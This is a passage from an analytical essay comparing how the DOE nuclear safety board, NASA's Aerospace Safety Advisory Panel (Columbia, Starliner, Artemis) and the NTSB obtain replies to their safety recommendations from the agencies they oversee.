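The remaining recourse is Congress. The twice-yearly reports on denials informed legislators of what the department was withholding, as intended. In response, Murray told the *Seattle Times* that the Board must be able to enter nuclear facilities and investigate, as quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). But that statement does not oblige the department to hand over documents. Congress could do more by attaching conditions to the department's budget, and the Senate could refuse to confirm the department's nominees until the President fills the Board's seats.

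A duty to reply therefore depends on other conditions. Someone must have the legal power to make recommendations, the board must be able to see enough to know what to recommend, and someone other than the board must impose consequences when the addressee doesn't reply. The nuclear board lost the power to make recommendations because of an ordinary retirement and an expired term. The Energy Department's statutory duty to answer recommendations is as strict as it was in 1988, but nobody has been able to issue a new one since October 2025.

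Restrictions were still in force on 23 November 2026, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on the Nevada site in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. Three days earlier, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, Murray and Kaptur had asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate Project Velocity. Among other things, they asked whether the department consulted any independent oversight bodies before it changed the directives. As the senior minority members of their appropriations subcommittees, they can request an investigation but cannot order one. They asked for a briefing within 30 days on its scope and timetable.

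## NASA's safety panel before and after the Columbia accident

The Energy Secretary still has a duty to reply to the Board's recommendations about the nuclear weapons sites, but the Board no longer has the power to make them. By contrast, NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel ("the Panel") still makes recommendations, and NASA usually answers them, though the law that created the Panel does not require it to.

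Congress created the Panel in August 1967, seven months after a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a ground test. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Congress wanted an independent body to oversee the safety of space flight.

### A reply by custom

The NASA Administrator appoints up to nine members to the Panel for six-year terms. The United States Code chapter *Safety* (2010) allows up to four of them to be NASA officers or employees, though few did serve in the years before the Columbia accident. The members choose their chair. They work part-time, and NASA pays those from outside government by the day.

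NASA's *Charter of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel* puts the Panel's running costs at about $700,000 a year, including up to two NASA employees as staff. The Administrator also appoints one of these employees as the Panel's executive director, who calls and adjourns every meeting and approves the agendas.

The full Panel meets about four times a year, with a public session and published minutes. Between meetings, members visit NASA centres and contractors. They number their recommendations by year, quarter and item, so 2008-02-01 came from the second quarterly meeting of 2008. The Panel also sends a public report to the Administrator and Congress each year. New Space Economy's *NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026) summarises the February 2026 report, which covered the Artemis Moon missions among other subjects.

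The statute places duties only on the Panel, which must review the safety studies and operations plans that NASA refers to it, advise on hazards and standards, and report. It does not require NASA to accept or reject a recommendation, give reasons or meet a deadline. Congress amended the law in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005 without adding a duty to reply, and the charter does not contain one either. NASA must keep two congressional committees informed of its activities, according to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, but it can do that without answering any particular recommendation.

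NASA therefore replies by long-standing custom. In 1988 the Administrator sent the Panel's chairman NASA's detailed response to the previous year's findings, including older items that the Panel still listed as open. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *2007 ASAP Annual Report* devotes about 60 pages to recommendations and NASA's responses. The custom sets no deadline, however, and NASA (2010) sent a response to recommendation 2008-02-01 in March 2010, more than 20 months after the meeting that produced it.

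| | The Board | The Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The President, with the Senate's consent | The NASA Administrator |
| Staff | About 110 in 2025 | Up to two NASA employees |
| Right to information | "Prompt and unfettered access", and subpoenas | None in the Panel's statute |
| Reply to a recommendation | The law requires a public acceptance or rejection within 45 days | NASA replies by custom, with no legal deadline |
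| After an acceptance | The Secretary owes a plan within 90 days | No legal duty to produce a plan |
| After a refusal | The Board can force a final decision and a report to Congress | The Panel can repeat its advice and tell Congress |

Like the Board, the Panel has no veto, so it can't stop a launch.

### Warnings about money, age and skill

After the Challenger accident killed seven astronauts in 1986, NASA rebuilt its safety organisation, then spent most of the 1990s cutting the cost of flying the Space Shuttle, its reusable spacecraft. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that the Shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in a decade. Its workforce fell from about 30,000 people in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002.

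In March 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the first space flights, described the Shuttle as "a mature and reliable system". It advised NASA to freeze the design, hand operations to a single contractor and shrink the safety organisation. The Panel objected two months later, writing that the assumption of maturity "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". NASA followed the committee's advice and gave most of the operations work to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two of its largest contractors.

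The Panel reviewed the new contract in November 1996 and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia investigators remarked that these "passing grades proved temporary". In 1999, after several close calls, NASA asked a separate team to examine the Shuttle. It found that managers were treating past success as a reason to accept more risk, and that cost-cutting was weakening their control of that risk. Some of the damage may have appeared only after 1996, but the Panel had approved the contract after seeing the danger in the general idea behind it.

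By 2001 the Panel was worried again. That September its chairman, Richard Blomberg, told a Senate subcommittee that NASA's planning and spending did not match the Shuttle's future risks (*Statement of Mr. Richard D. Blomberg*, 2001). He gave a fuller account to a House subcommittee in April 2002, just after his term ended. He said the latest annual report contained the strongest safety concern in his 15 years with the Panel (*Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*). The report's first finding was that current and proposed budgets could not maintain even the existing level of safety.

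Blomberg said that NASA had cancelled or postponed improvements that engineers had already designed, some of which would have directly reduced the risk of flight. Some test equipment still ran on vacuum tubes. A weld in a fuel line on a launch platform left over from the Apollo programme had recently failed during a countdown, and nobody had inspected it for many years. Hiring freezes had left too few people with critical skills, and the most experienced staff were retiring. He wanted NASA to plan on flying the Shuttle until at least 2022, because managers who expected to retire it soon would keep putting off repairs.

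Blomberg also reassured the subcommittee that the Panel believed "safety has not yet been compromised". He said he had never seen an operation as safety-conscious as NASA's human space flights, and that his concern was "not for the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that". But he added that nobody would know for certain when the safety margin had become too small.

### What NASA answered

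NASA sent Frederick Gregory, its head of space flight and a former Shuttle commander, to the same hearing. In *Statement of Frederick D. Gregory, Associate Administrator, NASA Office of Space Flight*, Gregory (2002) conceded part of the Panel's case, saying that spending on buildings and ground equipment had been "severely limited" for ten years. NASA now had a ranked list of repairs. It planned to have the current safety upgrades in the fleet by 2007 and was studying what it would need to fly the Shuttle until 2020. It had also been hiring and expected to have 1,986 civil servants working on the Shuttle that year, up from 1,819 in 1999.

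These were serious answers on the subjects the Panel had raised, but they did not address its findings one by one. Gregory said that NASA was still reviewing the Panel's "March 2001" report and would give its input in the coming months. He probably meant the March 2002 report. If the date was right, NASA had gone a year without a full reply, and no law prevented it from taking longer. The Columbia investigators found that nearly all the safety upgrades NASA had proposed in 2000 were either not approved or delayed.

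Broad and Hulse (2003) reported in *Experts fired after questioning safety* that NASA removed two consultants and five of the Panel's nine members after the 2002 warning. A sixth member, the retired admiral Bernard Kauderer, resigned in protest. Seymour Himmel, whom NASA removed after two decades on the Panel, thought the agency was punishing its critics. NASA replied that it had changed the Panel's charter to bring in younger and more skilled people. Replacing advisers who have watched the same programme for 20 years can be reasonable, but doing it just after their harshest report was bound to look like retaliation.

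### The hazard nobody raised

Pieces of insulating foam often broke off the Shuttle's large external fuel tank during launch and hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. Over 22 years of flights, managers had come to see this as a maintenance problem. Two Shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from one of the ramps where the tank joined the orbiter struck a booster rocket. Managers cleared the next flight by repeating old assessments, and nobody discussed the strike at the readiness review for Columbia.

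About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch in January 2003, foam broke away from the same area and damaged the left wing, according to the investigators' summary, which Spaceflight Now reprinted. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth. The orbiter broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

Blomberg's April 2002 testimony did not mention foam. The Panel feared what would happen as the Shuttle aged, whereas foam had been striking it since the early flights.

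NASA's records made the pattern of debris strikes hard to see. Its problem database included only strikes that managers had formally declared anomalies. Another list tracked 5,396 hazards. NASA had granted waivers allowing the Shuttle to fly with 3,233 of the most critical items on it, and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. Debris damage to the heat shield was on that list, with its own hazard report. The panel's nine part-time advisers could not have checked every entry, but they might reasonably have picked out this one, because it involved repeated damage to the crew's only protection from the heat of re-entry.

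### Criticism and resignation

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the Panel, in passing, "independent, but often not very influential". Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee were harsher, saying the Panel had failed to spot potential danger signs and that NASA should reconstitute it.

On 22 September, all nine members of the Panel and its two consultants resigned. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel members resign* (2003) quotes a cover letter in which the chair, Shirley McCarty, wrote that the resignations would give NASA and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel". One member called resigning the "honorable thing" to do, according to *NASA safety panel members resign* (2003).

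Others were angry with NASA. CBS News' *NASA Safety Panel Members Quit* reported that McCarty spoke of "a very big sense of frustration". McCarty said NASA had not been receptive to the Panel's requests for a way for crews to escape from a failing Shuttle and for safety officers who did not report to the managers running the flights. In a press extract collected in *September 2003* (Cowing, 2003), another member, Art Zygielbaum, complained that NASA was now neglecting safety flaws on the International Space Station. Representative Ralph Hall thought NASA had rarely heeded the Panel's advice.

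NASA evidently still valued some of the panel members who resigned. Two of them stayed on the task force checking NASA's response to the accident, according to Aviation Week's *Two NASA Safety Panel Members Who Resigned Still Advise on Shuttle*.

### Too little power or too little depth

The departing members were in effect complaining that the Panel lacked power, and there is good evidence for this. NASA rejected the Panel's 1995 warning about complacency, and the investigators later described NASA's safety culture as "reactive, complacent, and dominated by unjustified optimism". The loss of experienced staff also played a part in the accident. The Boeing engineers who estimated the damage while Columbia was in orbit were new to the work, because Boeing had recently moved it from California to Houston and few experienced people had followed. They used a computer model on a piece of foam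 about 400 times larger than the debris the model was designed for. The Panel had warned about losing people who knew the Shuttle's peculiarities, though it had not foreseen that particular move.

A duty to reply would have made NASA explain in 1995 why it preferred Kraft's view to the Panel's, but it would have done less to secure funding. The White House had required NASA to pay for the space station's cost overruns out of its human space flight budget, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. In 2002 an Administrator could have accepted every recommendation and still lacked the money to carry them out, as Energy Secretaries did with recommendations on plutonium.

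More power would have made no difference to how the Panel dealt with the foam. Even if Congress had given the Panel a veto over launches in 2002, it would have had no reason to use the veto on Columbia, because its former chairman had just said that the next few flights did not worry him. Requiring NASA to reply to recommendations would not have helped either, because nobody had made one about foam. The Panel needed somebody with the time and technical support to work through the hazard records and ask why the strikes continued. The mistaken reassurance of 1996 also supports this conclusion.

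The evidence that the Panel lacked independence is mixed. NASA chose its members, supplied its staff and removed most of its critics. Yet the Panel was blunt in 1995 and again in 2002, so dependence on NASA does not seem to have kept it from speaking out. Long familiarity with the agency may have done more harm. Blomberg praised NASA's attention to safety less than ten months before the accident, but the investigators found that the Shuttle's management lacked the attitude he admired.

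I think depth better explains the missed foam, while power and money better explain the wider decline. To address both, the investigators recommended a separate technical authority inside NASA, with its own funding from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. If it had existed in 2002, its engineers would have been required to examine the foam strikes and able to delay the next flight.

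### What NASA and Congress changed

NASA issued a new charter for the Panel in November 2003 and appointed new members, with retired vice admiral Joseph Dyer as chair. The members could now call on the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA names new safety advisory panel*. This gave them technical help that previous members had lacked, though the engineers providing it worked for NASA, the agency the Panel was reviewing.

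In December 2005, Congress made the Panel an adviser to Congress as well as to the Administrator, and added "management and culture related to safety" to its subjects. Congress also told the Panel to check whether NASA was following the Columbia investigators' recommendations, and to report on this every year until the Shuttle retired. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel Annual Reports* shows that the Panel had published annual reports since 1971, but skipped 2003 and switched to quarterly reports in 2004. The new law made the annual report compulsory.

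These changes legally required the Panel to advise Congress as well as the Administrator, so legislators could learn of a hazard directly from the Panel even if the Administrator ignored its warning. But Blomberg had already warned both chambers before the accident without getting the budget he thought the Shuttle needed. Congress also left the choice of members to the Administrator, and NASA still provides the Panel's staff and money.

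## NASA's safety panel on Starliner and Artemis

NASA owned the Shuttle, but after the Columbia accident it turned to private companies to carry astronauts. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing and SpaceX to develop capsules and fly astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX's $2.6 billion, according to *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). The companies' engineers now made many of the decisions that affected astronauts' safety, but the Panel still advised only NASA and Congress.

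### A second software fault

Boeing launched its Starliner capsule without a crew on 20 December 2019. A timer error left it in the wrong orbit, so it could not dock with the station and returned to Earth after two days. On 6 February 2020 Paul Hill, a member of the Panel, told a public meeting about another fault, which engineers had found in ground tests while the capsule was in orbit and corrected before re-entry. Without the correction, Hill said, the capsule could have moved uncontrollably as it separated from its service module, "with the potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". SpaceNews reported that neither NASA nor Boeing had discussed the fault before. The Panel recommended a review of how Boeing verified its software.

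The Space Review reports that both organisations took several hours to respond. Boeing's statement, which *NASA Safety Panel* reproduces, confirmed the fault in milder terms. It conceded that the thrusters would have fired incorrectly but called the consequences "unclear".

The next day, NASA's head of human spaceflight, Doug Loverro, more bluntly described the two faults as probable symptoms of a deeper problem with how Boeing designed and tested software (*Boeing Software Errors Could Have Doomed Starliner’s Uncrewed Test Flight*). NASA itself had briefed the Panel on that problem. According to a NASA notice quoted by Cowing (2020) in *ASAP*, a joint NASA-Boeing team was already investigating the flight. Boeing had also started to re-verify its code.

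The Panel therefore did not find the fault or start the review, but it did tell the public how serious the fault was. NASA and Boeing might have disclosed the fault at their briefing the next day, though Boeing's wording suggests they would have made it sound less alarming.

Boeing later accepted the joint team's recommendations and the Panel's "suggestions". NASASpaceflight (2020) reported that Boeing was auditing its software by late February. *Boeing's Starliner test flight had a 2nd critical software issue* (2020) describes the company as considering another uncrewed flight, which Starliner made in 2022. The Panel's warning strengthened the case for that flight, but the first capsule's failure to reach the station was reason enough for it.

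### The crewed flight of 2024

Starliner first carried astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and for a time it could not fully control its movement. The crew docked safely, but NASA decided to return the capsule without them. They stayed in orbit for more than eight months before returning in a SpaceX capsule.

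The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) praised NASA's decision to return Starliner without its crew. The Panel had wondered whether NASA would fully assess the SpaceX option, but NASA did, and it required proof that Starliner was safe before it would put the crew aboard. Another thruster failed during the empty capsule's return. Panel members had attended the flight readiness reviews and raised possible blind spots in separate meetings. They concluded that NASA's "commitment to safety is unshaken".

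The Panel's main criticism was that authority over decisions was unclear. Boeing had run an early meeting to assess the data, then a NASA board had asked for more analysis, and the Panel could not tell clearly how the two were related. It also could not tell how anyone had decided to waive a requirement for the crew module's thrusters to tolerate failures, apparently without the data to justify it. The Panel feared that contractors, whose interests might differ from NASA's, could end up making decisions about risk. It had asked senior NASA officials about this before the flight, and they had assured it that everyone understood their responsibilities.

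NASA's own investigation was much harsher. The Panel's January report mentioned plans for an independent team, which the agency chartered in February 2025. The team finished in November, and Jared Isaacman, the new Administrator, released its 311-page report on 19 February 2026. The investigators found hardware failures and, in words quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns." Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes people berating safety engineers on muted microphones and ignoring dissent.

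A year earlier the Panel had called open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely". The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, because contempt can occur without retaliation. But the Panel had also written that it watched for dismissive or disrespectful responses to safety concerns, and its account of Starliner contains little sign of them. Advisers who attend formal reviews may see less of this behaviour than engineers do.

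After the investigation, Isaacman classified the flight as a Type A mishap and promised changes in leadership. Type A is NASA's most serious category and covers losses of $2 million or more and unexpected departures from controlled flight. Isaacman put the loss at about $200 million, but NASA had not previously declared a mishap, which he attributed to concern for the programme's reputation.

The Panel had raised the same subject in public two months earlier, at a meeting on 19 December 2025 that isstracker.pl's *NASA safety panel recommends review of Artemis plans* describes. Its 2025 annual report, extracts of which appear in SpaceQ, argued that the failure to declare a mishap "weakened the institutional learning process" and confused NASA and Boeing staff about who owned the risk. Recommendation 2025-05-03 asked NASA to rewrite its rules so that any anomaly affecting the safety of a crew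 or spacecraft would lead to a timely declaration. (Recommendations from an annual report have 05 in place of the quarter.)

NASA's investigators had finished before the December meeting, so the Panel did not cause the inquiry, but it may have hurried the announcement. Isaacman called the news conference with about two hours' notice and told reporters that the Panel would brief Congress within the week. In his reply to the annual report, which NASA published in a news release, he cited the new classification and the corrective actions but did not promise to rewrite the rule.

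### Too many firsts

The Panel's recommendation on Artemis III concerned a planned mission to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole, which would be the first crewed lunar landing since 1972. The Panel's 2023 annual report had objected to the number of things NASA would be attempting for the first time on the mission.

The hardest of these was refuelling. SpaceX was building the lander as a version of its Starship rocket, which cannot leave Earth orbit without refuelling there. Other launches would have to bring up the propellant, a liquid so cold that it gradually boils away, and nobody had yet shown that one spacecraft could transfer it to another in orbit. The crew would then travel to the Moon in NASA's Orion capsule, dock with the new lander, go down to unfamiliar terrain, work in new spacesuits and rely on the lander to lift off again.

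The Panel called the combination of new operations on Artemis III a "stacking of firsts", according to *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* (2026). As an illustration, if six new operations each had an independent 98 per cent chance of working, all six would work about 89 per cent of the time. Trying some of them on an earlier flight lets engineers fix faults before a crew far from help depends on all of them at once.

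Members also doubted that the lander would be ready. By February 2026 Starship had made 11 test flights without reaching Earth orbit, and the version the mission needed had not flown. The lander would be about six times as tall as it was wide, and the Panel thought landing it on uneven, poorly lit ground "questionable at best".

In its 2025 annual report, released on 25 February 2026, the Panel concluded that Artemis III as planned "cannot be accomplished with appropriate margins of safety". In recommendation 2025-05-02, it asked NASA to reconsider the goals and overall design of Artemis III and the missions after it, so as to balance the risk better. It suggested spreading the first-time activities over several flights, as the Apollo programme had done.

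### What NASA changed

Isaacman replied that NASA was "already on the path to implementing change" and that the panel's report added urgency. Two days after the report came out, NASA (2026) changed Artemis III to a test in low Earth orbit and moved the Moon landing to the next mission.

| Date in 2026 | Change or event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Artemis III becomes an Earth-orbit test in 2027, with Orion docking with one or both commercial landers. Artemis IV becomes the first landing, in 2028 |
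| April | Artemis II carries four astronauts around the Moon |
| June | NASA names the Artemis III crew. The mission now involves three launches and two landers |
| 22 October | The Panel announces a coming recommendation to re-examine Artemis IV |
| 23 October | NASA keeps the 2028 landing and leaves the choice of lander until after testing |
| November | The Artemis III crew inspects its Orion capsule |

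The changes were close to what the Panel had asked for, but their announcement two days after its report is little evidence of its influence, because an agency cannot redesign a Moon programme that quickly. SpaceQ reported that Isaacman suggested the timing was a coincidence, because NASA had been discussing the changes for some time. However, the Panel had made the recommendation public before the report, on 19 December, the day after Isaacman took office and ten weeks before the announcement. It had been raising the underlying problem for about two years.

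NASA also had its own reasons for changing the Artemis program. *NASA Makes a "Course Correction" for the Artemis Program* (2026) reports that Isaacman argued NASA launched its Moon rocket too rarely for its teams to keep their skills. He also thought it risky to attempt a landing without first testing how Orion and the lander worked together, an argument the Panel had also made. China's plans for a crewed landing added pressure to fly more often.

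NASA added a test flight without postponing the landing. In a list of the planned missions, NASA (2026) explained that it had been aiming for a landing in early 2028 since mid-2025, and it kept that target. The Panel most likely strengthened a case that Isaacman already wanted to make.

The new Artemis III is still difficult. Malik (2026), in *NASA's ambitious Artemis 3 mission includes 3 giant rocket launches*, called it one of NASA's most complex missions ever. But its crew will be in Earth orbit if something goes wrong. NASA named the crew on 9 June, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Names Crewmembers For Challenging Artemis III Mission* (2026).

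### The risk moves to Artemis IV

The February recommendation also covered "subsequent missions", and many of the firsts had only moved to Artemis IV. In October the Panel welcomed the new Artemis III but said it would soon make almost the same recommendation about Artemis IV (Smith, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*, 2026).

Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the Panel, said it was concerned that NASA required only one uncrewed landing test of each new lander design before putting people aboard. In that test the lander would have to touch down and restart its engine, but it would not have to take off and return to lunar orbit. A crew could therefore be the first to try the lander's full ascent from the surface. The Panel wanted a detailed plan of ground and flight tests for every objective, including those the companies would test on their own uncrewed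 flights.

SpaceX planned to demonstrate propellant transfer in early 2027 and an uncrewed landing late that year. A crewed landing was due in 2028, so engineers would have little time to fix any problems found in these tests.

Isaacman gave an update on Artemis the next day. In his prepared remarks, published as *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026), he rejected the idea that "more time, more money, and flying less" make NASA's work safer. The remarks did not mention the Panel, and Isaacman had probably prepared them before its meeting, so they are poor evidence of how NASA will answer. They do show where NASA and the Panel might disagree. Both accept that more frequent flights give engineers experience, but a fixed landing date limits how much of it the engineers can use.

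Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Human Moon Mission Plans* (2026) reported that NASA was still aiming to land on the Moon by the end of 2028. According to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026), NASA would choose between the SpaceX and Blue Origin landers only when testing showed which was the obvious choice. That gives NASA some protection if one lander falls behind. Deal's *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (2026) still described Artemis III as a test in November, and a photograph in NASA's *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026) shows its crew with the capsule that month.

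### Years to close a recommendation

Ten weeks is unusually quick for NASA. Each of the Panel's annual reports lists the recommendations that are still open and those it closed during the year, so readers can follow a recommendation from year to year. The Panel discussed five of the older ones at some length in its 2024 report.

| Recommendation | What the Panel asked for | Position in January 2025 |
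|---|---|---|
| 2019-02-01 | An immediate move to new spacesuits for the space station | No replacement in development after a contractor withdrew |
| 2021-05-01 | A strategy for at least the next 20 years | Substantial progress |
| 2021-05-02 | A "board of directors" to manage risk across the agency | Substantial progress |
| 2022-05-01 | A funded plan for bringing the station down safely | Contract signed in June 2024; the Panel intended to close the recommendation |
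| 2023-04-01 | A detailed plan for replacing the station with commercial ones | Still "aspirational" |

The Panel does not say that NASA refused any of the five recommendations. Delay was a much bigger problem than disagreement, as it was during the nuclear board's first two decades. More than five years after the Panel asked for an "immediate" move to new spacesuits, astronauts were still using a design from the early Shuttle flights. All five are large requests that the Panel called ambitious, so NASA may deal with narrower ones faster.

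A legal duty to reply would have done little for the spacesuits, since NASA already agreed that it needed new ones. It might have helped more with the commercial stations. In its 2024 report, the Panel repeated its earlier questions about them, including how much the government was willing to invest. NASA could not answer all of these alone, but a deadline would have forced it to say which ones it could.

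The comparison also makes it seem less likely that NASA made the Artemis III decision simply to comply with the panel. NASA acted within weeks on a recommendation that suited a new Administrator's plans, but took years to act on others that needed money or a willing contractor.

Congress added little pressure. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, which oversees NASA, thanked the Panel for its 2025 report and called for stronger accountability. In the extract of his statement that the committee published, he did not ask NASA to adopt any particular recommendation.

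### Boeing, SpaceX and the Panel

The Panel has no formal role in advising companies, but NASA says one of the Panel's aims is to make the agency "and its contractors" introspective about critical systems. The Panel influences contractors in two ways.

In 2020, publicity forced Boeing to explain a fault that it had not disclosed. The company then publicly accepted suggestions from the Panel, although it had no duty to answer them. But the Panel knew about the fault only because NASA had told it. Without a government customer to report the fault, a company dealing directly with the Panel could have kept quiet.

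NASA could also set conditions for Boeing because it was buying the flights. After the 2024 flight, Isaacman announced that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers understood and corrected the technical causes of its problems. The Panel could only encourage NASA to impose that condition. Boeing, which had already absorbed more than $2 billion in extra costs, replied that it had made "substantial progress" on corrective actions and changed its culture.

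NASA's contracts can weaken this leverage. The Panel found that NASA's responsibility for the crew had sometimes clashed with a "services contract" mentality, in which the agency buys a flight and leaves the engineering to the seller. In recommendation 2025-05-01, the Panel asked NASA to structure its contracts so that the agency gets the technical information and oversight its responsibilities require. Isaacman agreed that NASA's light-touch approach had left it without enough knowledge to certify Starliner confidently, and he promised to rethink how NASA decides what to build and what to buy. If NASA follows through, the Panel will have changed what future contractors must disclose, which would probably have more effect than any single warning.

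NASA would find it hard to threaten SpaceX with the loss of the work, because SpaceX's main purpose for Starship is launching its own internet satellites and the Panel found it "difficult to imagine" another contractor matching the company's pace. In its 2024 report, the Panel praised SpaceX for telling NASA about anomalies, including those on other customers' missions, so the company's openness does not seem to depend only on such threats.

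SpaceX was less deferential in October 2026. Precourt told the public meeting that the Panel had heard fuelling the lander would take 22 launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied on X that this was wrong and the number would be six to eight. The difference affects how many launches must succeed, and how long propellant must stay cold in orbit, before a crew can leave for the Moon. Musk did not have to publish his calculation, and the Panel has no legal right to demand it.

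## Accident investigation boards and the agencies that must answer them

The Energy Department and NASA run the activities that their safety boards examine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs American air traffic control, but it also sets and enforces safety rules for airlines, aircraft manufacturers and pilots. Since 1975 the law has required its parent, the Department of Transportation, to answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The FAA's record is therefore good evidence of whether a duty to reply holds a regulator to account.

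The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. According to its *Safety Recommendations*, the board has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967 to federal agencies, state governments and companies. It cannot write a safety rule, ground an airline or fine a manufacturer.

### Ninety days to answer

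Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing to a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days of receiving it. The response must state whether the Secretary intends to adopt the recommendation in full, adopt it in part or refuse it. It must also include a proposed timetable for any part the Secretary intends to adopt and detailed reasons for refusing any part. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the response, and since 2024 the law has required it to do so in a free online database.

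In practice, the FAA and the department's other agencies write the replies. The department's internal order, DOT (2026), repeats the 90-day limit and adds a 30-day limit for recommendations that the NTSB marks as urgent.

This procedure is simpler than the nuclear one. The NTSB does not have to show the Secretary a draft, and it cannot force a second decision by reaffirming its advice. The Secretary sends Congress and the NTSB a yearly list, rather than a special report to Congress after each refusal. The list covers recommendations about airline operations that the department has refused or not yet carried out, and it explains any missed dates. It does not have to include recommendations about sightseeing helicopters, railways or pipelines.

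Congress has occasionally had to insist on answers. In 2002 it told pipeline safety officials to "fully comply" with the duty to reply, which suggests they had not been doing so. A year later it required regular reports on three subjects, including the safety of 15-passenger vans, and told the NTSB to notify two congressional committees if a report was more than 30 days late.

### Grading the answers

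The NTSB also grades each answer. NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* explains that a recommendation counts as awaiting a response until the recipient describes what it has done or will do, and when. Staff then assess the reply and draft a letter classifying it, which the board members approve. If the reply is acceptable but the work is unfinished, the recommendation stays open. It can also stay open if the reply is unacceptable, while the NTSB tries to change the recipient's mind. In 2025 the staff reviewed 132 responses and followed up 138 times by email or phone.

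The NTSB can close a recommendation in several ways. In an archived list of definitions, it reserved "acceptable action" for work that the recipient reports as complete and that complies with the recommendation. Other grades cover recipients who did more than the NTSB asked or found an acceptable alternative. The NTSB also closes recommendations that no longer apply because of later events, such as a company going out of business, and those it replaces with newer ones.

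The nuclear board and the Energy Department spent months arguing over whether the department's answer about Pantex was an acceptance. The NTSB settles such questions itself by grading agencies' replies, which matters because agencies rarely describe their own answers as refusals. A 2024 law requires it to publish its reasons for closing any recommendation to a federal agency as unacceptable, alongside a summary of the agency's reply. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists seven such cases, six involving the FAA and one involving the Coast Guard. In six of the seven, the agency maintained that it had already done enough.

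Three of the FAA cases date from 2019 and concern operators that carry paying passengers under a legal exception for work such as aerial photography. The NTSB wanted the FAA to define that work narrowly, give its inspectors guidance on the operators' hazards, and bring all air tours under one set of national standards. According to the NTSB's summaries of the replies, the FAA defended its flexible approach to "aerial work" in the same way each time. In two of the cases it also cited a new rule requiring many operators to have a safety management system, a company's programme for finding and controlling hazards. The NTSB answered that such a programme was no substitute for national standards and did not remove the exception.

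In another case, the NTSB asked the FAA to make designers of future airliners show that they had dealt with the risk of a mechanic crossing the wires of the antiskid brakes. The FAA replied that it was writing a rule on the subject and could not discuss the NTSB's comments in the meantime. It published the rule in August 2024 without addressing the comments. The Energy Department had similarly declined to commit to the outcome of a future rulemaking.

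Cost does not explain every refusal. One NTSB recommendation asked the FAA only to tell its inspectors about an accident and remind them of existing guidance on airlines going through mergers, bankruptcies or high staff turnover. The FAA could have done this with a new bulletin at almost no cost, but it pointed to one that it had sent before the recommendation and that did not mention the guidance.

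### What the figures show

The table below uses the annual report's figures for 2025. The percentages are the share of closed recommendations that the NTSB graded acceptable.

| Recipient | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Share acceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Rest of the Transportation Department | 18 | 0 | 100% | 126 |
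| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Companies, states, associations and others | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not listed |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% | Not listed |

The NTSB's website gives lower totals for the same year, 67 acceptable and 9 unacceptable, but the overall rate is almost the same, at 88 per cent. The FAA's rate is based on only 15 closures, so a few decisions could change it considerably. The year also had fewer acceptable closures than the 2021 to 2025 average of 188 a year.

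Figures covering longer periods are mixed. After issuing about 12,100 recommendations, the NTSB put its success rate at almost 82 per cent, according to AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, produced with Indiana University's Arnolt Center, examined the 1,396 aviation recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000. The NTSB had either closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them with a new recommendation after a later crash.

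The NTSB says that closing a recommendation usually takes several years. The six failed recommendations to the FAA that it closed in 2025 dated from 2019 and 2021. The failed recommendation to the Coast Guard dated from 2012 and asked the service to test its civilian staff for alcohol as well as drugs after serious accidents. Failures may take longer to close than successes because the NTSB keeps trying to get the recommendation adopted. By comparison, De Havilland Canada received three recommendations in 2023 about a seaplane crash that had killed ten people. It changed its maintenance manual and warned operators about unapproved parts, and the NTSB closed all three in April 2026.

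### Why a high rate can mislead

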